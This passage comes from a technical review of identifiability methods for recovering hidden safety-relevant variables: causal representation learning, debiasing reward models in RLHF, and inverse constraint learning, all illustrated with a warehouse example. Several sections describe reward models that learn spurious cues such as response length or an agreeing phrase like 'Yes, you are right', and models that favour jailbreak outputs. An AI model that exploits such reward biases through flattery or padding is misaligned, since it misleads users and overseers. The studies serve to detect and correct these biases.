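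For general mixing, *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* uses what stays the same across environments. Suppose the switch of supplier leaves the distribution of heat and lighting unchanged. We can train a network to find a part of its representation that has the same distribution before and after the switch and keeps all the information about the unchanged variables. The paper proves that this part contains only heat and lighting, although it may mix the two. The proof requires the other variables to change enough that including any of them would make the distribution differ before and after the switch.

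This result lets the overseer isolate the variables that the switch of supplier did not affect. But the overseer is looking for vapour, which the switch did affect and which therefore stays mixed with the other variables. The network can also recover the group of changed variables only if that group is independent of the unchanged one, and even then only as a group. To isolate vapour, the overseer would need a comparison in which vapour alone stays the same in some known respect.

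The same paper argues that these theorems depend on known invariances, which need not come from causal interventions. Its evidence is an experiment on three variables, in which the first affects the second and the second affects the third. The researchers replaced the second variable's values with new random ones but kept the third responding to the old values. No real intervention could do this, because the third variable would respond to the new values. Still, the distributions of the first and third variables stayed the same, and a standard method recovered both variables. The representation explained 86% of the variation in the first and 87% in the third, but only 7% in the second.

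The argument seems right for recovering variables, and it widens the choice of useful data. An overseer can use two cameras that film the same crate, or any other comparison in which something is known to stay fixed. But the overseer also needs to know which variables affect which to predict what sealing the crates would do, and finding that out still requires causal assumptions, as the paper acknowledges.

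### Looking for a rule that works everywhere

An overseer can use the labels from all environments to look for a rule that does not change between them, instead of recovering the variables. Invariant risk minimisation does this by learning a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment. The colour rule fails this test because a red crate always holds solvent in warehouse 1 but has a 60% chance of holding it in warehouse 2. A related method penalises differences in a predictor's error between environments.

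*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* tests such a penalty on videos of ants in groups of three. A network labelled each frame as grooming or not, and the researchers used its labels to estimate the effect of a chemical on grooming. In one of the two test designs, treating each video as an environment and penalising differences in error between videos reduced the bias in the estimate, on average, from about 100% of the true effect to 20%. Accuracy fell with a stronger penalty.

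These methods can fail badly when there are too few environments. One example uses three other buildings, where half of the crates hold solvent and each image contains two surface cues, such as depth of colour and size of lid. The cues vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The table gives their averages for solvent crates, and other crates have the same averages with the opposite sign.

| Building | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 1 + 2 × cue 2 |
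|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −3 | −4 |

Each cue changes in strength between A and B, but the weighted sum in the last column behaves the same way in both. A rule that forbids crates with a positive sum misclassifies 1.3% of crates in either building. If a rule based on the genuine signs of solvent in the image misclassified 5%, a method that looked for the most accurate invariant rule would select the one based on the cues. In building C, that cue-based rule misclassifies 96% of crates.

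In general, each building adds one equation that the weights on the cues must satisfy. If there are no more buildings than misleading cues, some set of weights will usually satisfy every equation. The overseer therefore needs more buildings than there are misleading cues, and a camera image can contain thousands of these cues.

Even that may not be enough if the network is flexible. Suppose each building has its own floor, which is visible in every image. The network can recognise the building from the floor and then apply whatever cue works there. It could then output the correct probability of danger in every training building and pass the invariance test. In a building with a new floor, it might not pick a useful cue. More buildings help only if the images overlap enough to prevent this, or if the overseer restricts what the network can learn.

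### What the overseer would have to do

Each assumption in these theorems translates into work for the overseer.

| Assumption | What the overseer would have to do |
|---|---|
| The labelling rule stays the same | Give officers at every site a common set of crates to label, and compare the results |
| The mixing function stays the same | Use identical cameras, lenses and settings at every site |
| Each intervention is perfect | Set the variable at random, without regard to its usual causes |
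| Each intervention changes one variable | Keep staff, suppliers and layout the same while making the change |
| The interventions cover every variable | Repeat this for lighting, colour and everything else that affects the image |
| The environments are diverse enough | Choose sites that differ in many independent ways, and count them against the number of variables |
| The mixing function is invertible | Install sensors that together respond to every underlying variable |

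Perfect interventions on single variables are hard to arrange because, as Jin and Syrgkanis point out, it is unclear how to change only one variable when the variables are unknown. A manager who can randomise which crates hold solvent, for example, already knows that solvent is worth investigating. Most of the theorems partly avoid this circularity because they do not require the overseer to know which variable each intervention targets. The manager could try changes that make sense for other reasons, such as new lids, better ventilation or a different supplier, and some of these may happen to affect only one variable. Squires and colleagues describe a statistical test of whether the data fit the assumption that each intervention affects one variable, but the test applies to their linear model.

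Invertibility is a different kind of assumption, because no choice of environments can make up for its failure. Suppose a new supplier cuts the share of solvent crates in warehouse 2 from 60% to 10% and changes nothing else. The distribution of images stays the same, because content does not affect the images. The proof for vapour and heat rests entirely on the ratio between the image densities in two environments. Here that ratio is 1 for every image, so it cannot help identify content.

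Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, relax the requirement in the linear case. One perfect intervention per variable is enough to recover the model's parameters, even if there are more underlying variables than observed ones. But in that case many combinations of values produce the same observation, so knowing the parameters isn't enough to tell what a particular crate holds. A variable that has no effect on any observation would also still be undetectable.

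The labels do change with the new supplier. If the officers read the shipping papers and keep to the same standard, they label 10% of heater placements unsafe instead of 60%. The overseer can infer that the supplier affects something dangerous that the camera doesn't record, and can set a different rule for each supplier. With a limit of 20%, for example, the robot could put the new supplier's crates beside the heater but not the old one's. One in ten of the new supplier's crates placed there would still catch fire, and the robot could not tell which without a sensor that detects solvent.

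## How have these methods performed on human feedback data?

Researchers have applied identifiability theory to real human judgements mainly through reward models. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two responses to a prompt they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

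In human feedback data, the text is the raw observation and the preferences are the behaviour labels. Several features of the text may explain the labels equally well. For example, if correct answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will then write longer answers whether or not they are correct. Researchers can test remedies on real text using large public collections of preference labels.

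### Comparisons lose the size of the harm

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when the labels depend on a variable the model doesn't receive, which they call hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it.

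A standard reward model gives each response a one utility u(a), and assumes that people prefer a to b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned utilities rank responses by their Borda count,

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b),

where A is the set of responses and p(a, b) is the probability, averaged over the hidden context, that a labeller prefers a to b. At the best fit, a response's predicted wins plus a small penalty proportional to its utility equal its actual wins. Both terms rise with utility, so responses that win more often get higher utilities.

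The Borda count depends on how often a response wins, not on how much is at stake. Suppose the officer in warehouse 1 compares two places for the same crate, one beside the heater and one at the far end. The heater spot saves a minute, so the officer prefers it for the 70% of crates without solvent. A reward model trained on these comparisons, without the contents as input, will then score the heater spot higher for every crate. If the minute is worth 1 point and a fire is worth −1,000, the heater spot averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −299.3 points. Numerical utility scores would avoid this mistake, because least-squares regression on them converges to their average over the hidden context. Unlike safe/unsafe labels, these comparisons do not give the overseer the average harm.

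Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the text affects the labels. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, people chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other, the response that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. The researchers combined the two parts without labelling which instruction applied. The learned distributions revealed this hidden context and showed uncertainty where the two aims conflict. Penalising responses with uncertain utilities also made the model much less likely to prefer the results of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

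A wide distribution, like conflicting labels, doesn't show which variable is missing, and it can also result from random mistakes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses differences between users by modelling their preferences separately instead of averaging them.

### Users who write their own prompts

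Hidden context causes a further problem when it also affects which texts people judge. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model might then predict that everyone who asks about such topics wants jargon. The user's expertise is a confounder because it influences both the prompt and the preference.

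They prove that a reward model can predict preferences for texts it has never seen under four assumptions:

- The recorded label is the one the person would give to that prompt and pair of responses.
- No unrecorded variable affects both which texts a person sees and what that person prefers.
- The reward depends on the text only through a set of underlying features.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of occurring.

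The average label for a new text then equals the average label for known texts with the same features. This result assumes we already know the function from text to features, so it does not show how to discover a missing feature. In warehouse 1, the last assumption fails for colour and content because there are never red crates of water.

Their first experiment shows that even an imperfect correlation can do damage. They took responses from the UltraFeedback dataset already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and computed preference labels from a weighted sum of the two scores. The reward model received the text and the labels but not the scores. They then tested it on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

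| Correlation of the two features in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The correlation between the two features in the full dataset is 0.63. With unlimited data, the reward models could in principle separate the features at any of these correlations, but they had only 15,000 examples.

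The second experiment used HH-RLHF and varied how often a user's aim, helpfulness or harmlessness, matched the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for each prompt based on the other aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three reward models that all received the user's aim. The basic model took the aim as an extra input. The second model computed a shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model also had a network that predicted the aim from the representation, and training changed the representation to make this prediction fail. This was meant to remove information about the type of prompt, which would otherwise be misleadingly useful because of its link to the aim.

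The table gives accuracy on prompts that did not match the user's aim, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training prompts that match the aim | Basic | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did better than the basic model when the training data contained some mismatched prompts, but slightly worse when they contained none. The original HH-RLHF data contain no mismatched prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users' aims are usually unknown, and suggest asking people for their reasons or inferring their aims from other data about them.

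### Removing a feature that someone can name

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* starts from a spurious feature that engineers already suspect, such as length or flattery, and has them supply a surrogate S, a recorded quantity that tracks it. The first theorem assumes that an invertible function generates the text from two groups of underlying variables. The spurious group depends on S, and the bias-free group is independent of it. If every event that involves the spurious group changes in probability under some change in S, the bias-free group is identifiable up to an invertible transformation. The argument resembles the one about switching supplier while heat and lighting stay the same, with S in place of the supplier.

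The theorem's definition of "spurious" creates a safety risk. In warehouse 1, an overseer who rightly suspects the colour rule might use colour as the surrogate. Because content depends on colour there, the method would classify content as spurious and discard it, even though content causes the fires.

A second theorem needs no surrogate and is closer to the overseer's problem. It adapts the sparsity argument of Lachapelle and colleagues by treating each labeller as a separate task. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the variables, and with enough variety among labellers, the variables they all use are identifiable as a group. These are the genuine causes of preference if every labeller uses all the genuine causes and no spurious variable influences everyone. Officers could satisfy this condition if they all react to solvent but only some worry about dents. If they all worry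 about dents, the method will treat dents as a genuine cause. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for an AI judge that favours long responses.

*Debiasing Reward Models* tests only the method with a surrogate. In simulations where the researchers knew the true variables, they measured how well the recovered group predicted the true group, and vice versa. The average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.83. This tests recovery directly, but on artificial data.

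The tests on text measured accuracy instead. In one test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred response for 80% of the training prompts in which the user suggested the correct answer. They added it to the rejected response for 20% of the prompts in which the user was wrong. In another, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then weakened or reversed these links in the test data. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the test sets.

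| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the bias-free group | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Standard with a penalty for depending on the spurious feature | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The standard model did worse than chance on the reviews because it had learned a cue that later predicted the wrong label. The new method avoided most of this loss, but its accuracy was still modest at 0.60. A model trained only on the supposedly spurious group reached 0.53, and a measure of its reliance on the colour and size cues was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the bias-free group. The split therefore had some of the intended effect, but the researchers could not check whether the method had recovered the true variables behind the text because they did not know what those variables were.

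### Separating features without naming them

Engineers may not know which spurious features to look for, so *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the language model's internal representation into two parts without using a surrogate. The reward depends only on the first part, which training keeps as small as possible. Training also removes information from the second part that an adversary could use to predict preferences. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.

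This paper's theorem covers data from several environments that change only the spurious variables. It again assumes an invertible mixing function, and it requires enough variation between environments to expose any dependence on a spurious variable. The learned representation must have the same distribution in every environment and contain everything needed to predict the reward. If the true causes of the reward are also the minimum information needed to predict it, they can be identified up to an invertible transformation.

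The training method does not use environment labels, so it does not enforce the condition that the representation stays the same across environments. The adversary removes useful information from the second part, but spurious information can still remain in the first. In warehouse 1, colour predicts the labels perfectly, so the method could put colour in the first part and still satisfy all its training objectives.

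The method still improved predictions. Yang and colleagues compared it with a standard reward model and with GoalRM and InfoRM, two reward models that learn special representations. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

| Test data | Yang and colleagues | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar datasets | 70.1% | 68.3% |
| Mathematics, new datasets | 85.6% | 83.0% |
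| Dialogue, familiar datasets | 72.3% | 71.1% |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 62.3% | 60.7% |

Language models trained with this reward model also solved more of the mathematics problems in the new datasets, 89.6% against 88.5% with GoalRM. The gains in robustness were larger. In one test, the researchers put a stock opening phrase before 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When they added the phrase at random to test data from the same sources, the new model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points and the standard model's fell by 11.4. The new model's scores for mathematical answers also varied less with answer length than the scores from two methods designed to correct for length.

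In the most informative test, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in a mathematical solution, from correct to incorrect or the reverse, and checked whether the reward moved in the right direction. Their model's reward did so in about 86% of cases, compared with about 64% for the standard model and 70% for GoalRM. This is good evidence that their model responds to a genuine cause of the reward. But the researchers knew in advance that the final answer mattered, so they did not test whether the method could discover an unknown cause.

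### High scores for poor recovery

Simulations can test directly whether a method recovers the true variables, but the usual score, the average correlation between recovered and true variables, can mislead. It matches each recovered variable with a different true one and averages the strengths of their correlations. Several experiments in earlier sections reported this score, and Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found it in 25 of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA.

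One of their failure cases involves correlated variables. Let V be a crate's vapour and W its weight, both with variance 1 and with correlation ρ, and let a method recover the mixtures 2V + W and V + 2W. The correlation between the first mixture and V is

(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ),

and by symmetry this is also the correlation between the second mixture and W. The score is 0.89 when ρ = 0 but 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, although the method mixes the variables in exactly the same way. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score for mixtures of this general kind approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect. Theorems that allow correlated variables therefore need a different test.

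The score can also stay high when a representation loses a variable. Joshi and colleagues built representations that kept some of the true variables and dropped the rest. The score stayed at 1.0 even when only one variable remained, because it averages only over matched pairs. A method that recovered the warehouse lighting perfectly but missed vapour and heat would therefore score 1.0. Noise can also score well when there are few samples. Random numbers scored 0.83 when there were as many outputs as true variables and only twice as many samples as outputs.

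For correlated variables, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², which measures how much information about the true variables a representation retains. R² doesn't show whether the representation separates the variables, but it suits *Debiasing Reward Models*, whose theorem guarantees only that they are recovered as a group. Joshi and colleagues also recommend reporting the score of a random representation for comparison. They built the representations in their failure cases by hand, so these cases show what can go wrong with a score but not how often it does in trained networks.

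### A known spurious feature and an unknown harmful one

The three reward-model studies aimed to predict preferences reliably when misleading correlations change. This differs from what an overseer needs, which is to identify the hidden variable that determines safety.

| Study | Information beyond text and preferences | Tests on text | Test of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | The user's aim | Accuracy when aim and prompt type no longer match | None |
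| *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* | A surrogate for the spurious feature | Accuracy and bias when the spurious link changes | Simulated data only |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Accuracy on new data, effects of length and a stock phrase, response to a changed answer | None |

Engineers can correct for length because they already know that reward models tend to score longer responses higher. They test whether a spurious feature affects the reward by varying that feature, so they cannot run the same test on a harmful variable that nobody has named. Removing a spurious feature also doesn't identify the harmful one, just as ruling out colour in warehouse 2 did not identify solvent.

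Researchers could run a more relevant experiment on HH-RLHF by withholding the labeller's aim, giving the method only the texts and preferences, and checking whether it recovers the aim behind each label. They would need the version with the added labels, because the type of prompt reveals the aim in the original data, and a method could succeed by recognising the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also propose generating pairs of responses that differ in a single underlying feature. A preference between two such responses would show whether that feature matters, but someone would first have to think of the feature and be able to change it without changing others.

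## What does an expert's behaviour reveal about an unstated constraint?

An experienced driver can act on a feature that nobody has named. In warehouse 1, using the space beside the heater saves a minute per crate, so a driver who keeps leaving it empty probably has a reason. Each such choice is an implicit behaviour label, because it suggests the driver considers it unsafe to put a crate there. Avoiding a corner that nobody wants to use provides no such evidence, since the driver would stay away whether or not it was dangerous.

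Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. The reward function gives points for each action in each state, and the expert acts to collect the most points, perhaps with some randomness. Inverse constraint learning starts from a known reward, such as the minutes saved, and infers which actions the expert treats as forbidden. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver may avoid the heater because of a safety rule or because they dislike the warmth.

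### Rewards that the expert passes up

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a formula. They model an expert who chooses a trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) with probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories. A constraint C removes some trajectories and leaves a smaller sum, Z(C). The likelihood of N independent demonstrations is then

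e^R(ξ₁) · … · e^R(ξ_N) / Z(C)^N,

unless C forbids one of them, in which case it is zero. The rewards are fixed, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding any demonstration. In other words, it removes the trajectories that an unconstrained expert would have taken most often.

Suppose the heater space is worth 1 point and the far end 0. An unconstrained driver would choose the heater space for e/(e + 1), or 73%, of the crates. The probability that this driver would put ten crates in a row at the far end is about two in a million, whereas a driver following a rule against the heater space would be certain to do so. If the heater space were worth −10 points instead, an unconstrained driver would avoid it ten times in a row with a probability of 99.95%, so the same record would be almost no evidence of a rule.

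Without further limits, this method always selects the strictest possible constraint, which forbids everything the expert was not seen doing. Scobee and Sastry therefore build the constraint from pieces that each forbid one state, action or feature. The algorithm adds the piece that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when another piece would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. This works if the true constraint is simple in terms of the state features, but it cannot identify a ban on solvent if those features are only position and weight.

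They tested the algorithm on a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it found were real, but it missed a forbidden diagonal move that the agent would hardly ever have wanted to make. They also learned a reward from walks across an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle placed there. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as forbidden.

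Other work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows actions to have random outcomes and estimates how much risk the expert tolerates. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) searches for trajectories with a lower value of the expert's cost function than the demonstrations. If the expert is optimal, each of these trajectories must break a constraint somewhere. The method combines them with the safe demonstrations to learn a guaranteed subset of the unsafe set.

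### One constraint and many tasks

A driver who delivers only to the south door never enters the northern aisles, and a learner could wrongly infer that those aisles are forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reduces this excess caution by combining tasks that share a constraint. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the warehouse, deliveries to the north door would show that the northern aisles are allowed. If drivers still avoid the heater space when crossing it would save time on every route, a rule against entering it becomes more likely.

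The method is a game between two programs. One finds the most rewarding behaviour for each task under the current constraint. The other then chooses a new constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's, averaged over the tasks. They repeat these steps until the constraint forbids any shortcut that the experts consistently refuse. The method can't determine whether a place is forbidden if no task gives a reason to go there.

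Excess caution can also come from how a method scores whole trajectories. Many methods estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that one unfamiliar step can then make an entire trajectory look unsafe. Even if each of 50 steps looks 95% safe, the trajectory scores only 8%. Their alternative assesses individual steps and learns a policy that can return to familiar, safe states. It does not try to recover the constraint, so an overseer would learn little from it about what the drivers are avoiding.

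These methods are all hard to check against real experts. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow. They therefore add artificial constraints, such as limits on speed and distance, and train simulated experts to obey them. A good score on their benchmark shows that a method can recover a constraint the researchers wrote themselves.

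### When the reward is unknown too

If the overseer doesn't know the reward, demonstrations leave more undetermined. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units. Adding the same number of points to every state, or multiplying all points by a positive number, changes no decision in any environment. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far. An agent in a maze might walk straight to square x and ignore square y, even though y is also worth something. If the observer adds walls that make x far away and y close, the agent may go to y instead.

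Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment can learn the rewards of d states to within ε, apart from the units, from only about log(d/ε) environments. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The comparisons for different states can run in parallel, so 1,000 states and a precision of 1% require about 27 environments (10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the odds).

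In the warehouse, the worst state may be a fire, so the gamble would require a real risk of fire. The observer could use a simulator instead, but only if its designers had included solvent. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, and prove that picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal. In their 10 × 10 mazes, one square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1. With the best method that used a single maze, the estimate for at least one square was still off by more than 5 points on average.

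Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what one expert leaves open. Their expert chooses better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Let π(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s, λ the amount of randomness, γ the weight on the next step's future (the discount factor), and T(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. For any function v, the reward

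r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where the sum runs over all next states s′. The function v gives the value of being in each state, and the observer is free to choose it. With n states, n numbers remain undetermined. A driver who avoids an aisle may dislike the aisle itself or the place it leads to, and the demonstrations reveal only the total.

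*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a version of this result from finite sets of states and actions to more general sets. It adds that the reward is unconstrained on anything that has zero probability under the expert's behaviour.

Observing a second expert with the same reward can help show whether the driver is avoiding the aisle itself or the place it leads to. If the manager reroutes the aisle and the driver still avoids it, the aisle itself is the more likely cause. An expert who cares less about the future can also help, because they give less weight to where the aisle leads. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts determines their shared reward up to an added constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough.

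*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two experts' behaviour is enough to identify the reward they share. Because the reward is the same for both, their two value functions must satisfy a set of linear equations. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required.

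Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant, if some state variable depends only on its own previous value. A crate's contents are such a variable if drivers can't influence which crate comes next. For example, if drivers dislike solvent crates equally wherever they put them, the dislike never changes a choice, so no demonstration can reveal it.

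That ambiguity is harmless because it also makes no difference to where a robot should put the crates. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which every reward that fits the experts' behaviour leads to optimal behaviour in a given new environment. In a simulated grid with wind that the agent cannot affect, four experts in different winds were enough to train an agent that behaved optimally in other winds, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a company's investments, the reward became fully identifiable once the researchers specified that it was a weighted sum of three known features. This remedy requires knowing the relevant features, so an overseer whose list of features leaves out content cannot use it.

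### Limits that change the apparent reward

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies experts who maximise an unknown reward while keeping expected harm below a limit. Even when the observer knows the harm function and the limit, the result of Cao and colleagues for a single expert generally no longer holds, and more than n numbers may remain undetermined. For behaviour to transfer in general to new dynamics and limits, the observer must know the reward up to a constant.

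For example, suppose new drivers in warehouse 1 cannot smell solvent, value the heater space at 1 point, and may cause fires with at most 10% of crates. Since 30% of the crates there hold solvent, the drivers can put one crate in three beside the heater. An observer who ignored the limit would infer that the space is worth log(½), or −0.69 points, because an unconstrained driver with that reward would also put a third of the crates there. A robot with this reward behaves correctly in warehouse 1. In warehouse 2, where 60% of crates hold solvent, it still puts a third of the crates beside the heater, so 20% of all crates burn. A robot that had learned the true reward and the limit separately would put only one crate in six there.

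| Result | What the observer sees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | One expert | One number per state |
| Cao and colleagues; Rolland and colleagues | Two experts in sufficiently different environments, or with different discount factors | An added constant |
| Rolland and colleagues | Any number of experts, with a state variable that nothing else affects | More than an added constant |
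| Amin and Singh | An expert in about log(d/ε) environments of the observer's choice | Units, and an error of at most ε |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | One expert who obeys a known limit | Possibly more than one number per state |

### The learned constraint depends on the expert's vehicle

Even with a known reward and a perfect expert, inverse constraint learning may not recover the rule that the expert follows. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that it learns the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set. The failure set contains the states where failure has already happened, such as a car having hit a tree. The tube also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car heading for a tree too fast to stop or swerve.

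An expert who avoids the failure set provably behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube will fail, so an expert who never fails never enters it. The tube also contains the failure set, so an expert who avoids the tube never fails. Safe demonstrations therefore look the same under either rule. Another theorem shows that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning, with exact optimisation and an expert who acts somewhat randomly, recovers the tube.

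The tube depends on how the vehicle moves. Suppose failure means hitting the heater at the end of a narrow aisle, and the expert's forklift approaches at 2 metres per second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate.

| Vehicle | Braking rate (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Effect of the rule learned from the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's forklift | 1 | 2 m | Correct |
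| Heavy robot | 0.5 | 4 m | Allows positions 2 to 4 m away, where a crash is already unavoidable |
| Light robot | 2 | 1 m | Forbids safe positions 1 to 2 m away |

The rule is useful for the forklift because it gives a warning while the forklift can still stop. But as Qadri and colleagues point out, the learned constraint cannot simply be transferred from one vehicle to another. For the heavy robot, an overseer needs the heater's location and a model of the robot's brakes, from which standard methods can compute a new tube.

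*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns both the constraint and the vehicle's motion from the demonstrations. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for optimal behaviour under a constraint, which imply that at each point either the constraint is not binding or the expert is exactly at its limit. If a driver passes the heater at 2 metres when 1.9 metres would be faster, the limit is probably at 2 metres.

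The method then uses its model of the vehicle to generate trajectories close to the demonstrations but with higher reward, so nobody has to drive them. It treats these as examples of unsafe behaviour, because the expert would have chosen them if they were safe. The main version of the method assumes the reward is known. The vehicle model describes the expert's vehicle, so the method gives no reason to expect the constraint to suit a different vehicle. In simulated robot control tasks, the method learned safer constraints from less data than existing methods that also learn from a fixed dataset. One of those existing methods needs records that may include unsafe behaviour.

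### When the expert notices what the learner cannot

All of these methods assume that the learner's features include whatever the expert reacts to. Suppose an experienced driver in warehouse 1 can smell which crates contain solvent, and puts every harmless crate beside the heater and every solvent crate elsewhere. The software records only position and weight, so the crates look identical in its data, and the driver puts 70% of them beside the heater.

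The method of Scobee and Sastry would infer no constraint on the heater space, because it cannot forbid anything the expert did. The records also look normal, because the unconstrained driver in the earlier example would use the space for 73% of crates, close to the expert's 70%. A robot that copied the 70% rate but chose crates at random would set 21% of all crates on fire (0.7 × 0.3), while the expert would cause no fires.

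Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a similar example from traffic in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Drones film cars on a motorway and record their speeds and positions, but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified model with binary variables, the right action depends on the light. The human driver always succeeds, but a learner that perfectly copies how often the driver takes each action in each recorded situation succeeds half the time. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds that human drivers can hear horns and screeching tyres, which a self-driving car with only cameras or lidar (laser distance sensors) would miss.

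Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim call an expert's performance imitable if the observed data determine a policy that matches that performance in every model with the assumed causal graph. They prove that the performance is imitable if and only if the learner can see a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the expert's action and the outcome. Formally, the action and the outcome must be independent given those variables once all arrows out of the action are removed from the graph. The learner can then copy how often the expert takes each action for each value of those variables.

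A crate's contents cause a problem for a robot copying the driver because they influence both where the driver puts the crate and whether it burns. A hidden variable that influences only the driver's choice doesn't cause this problem. Suppose drivers kept one supplier's crates away from the heater because they disliked the supplier's logo. A robot that used the space near the heater as often as the drivers did would cause the same number of fires, even if it knew nothing about the logo or about fire.

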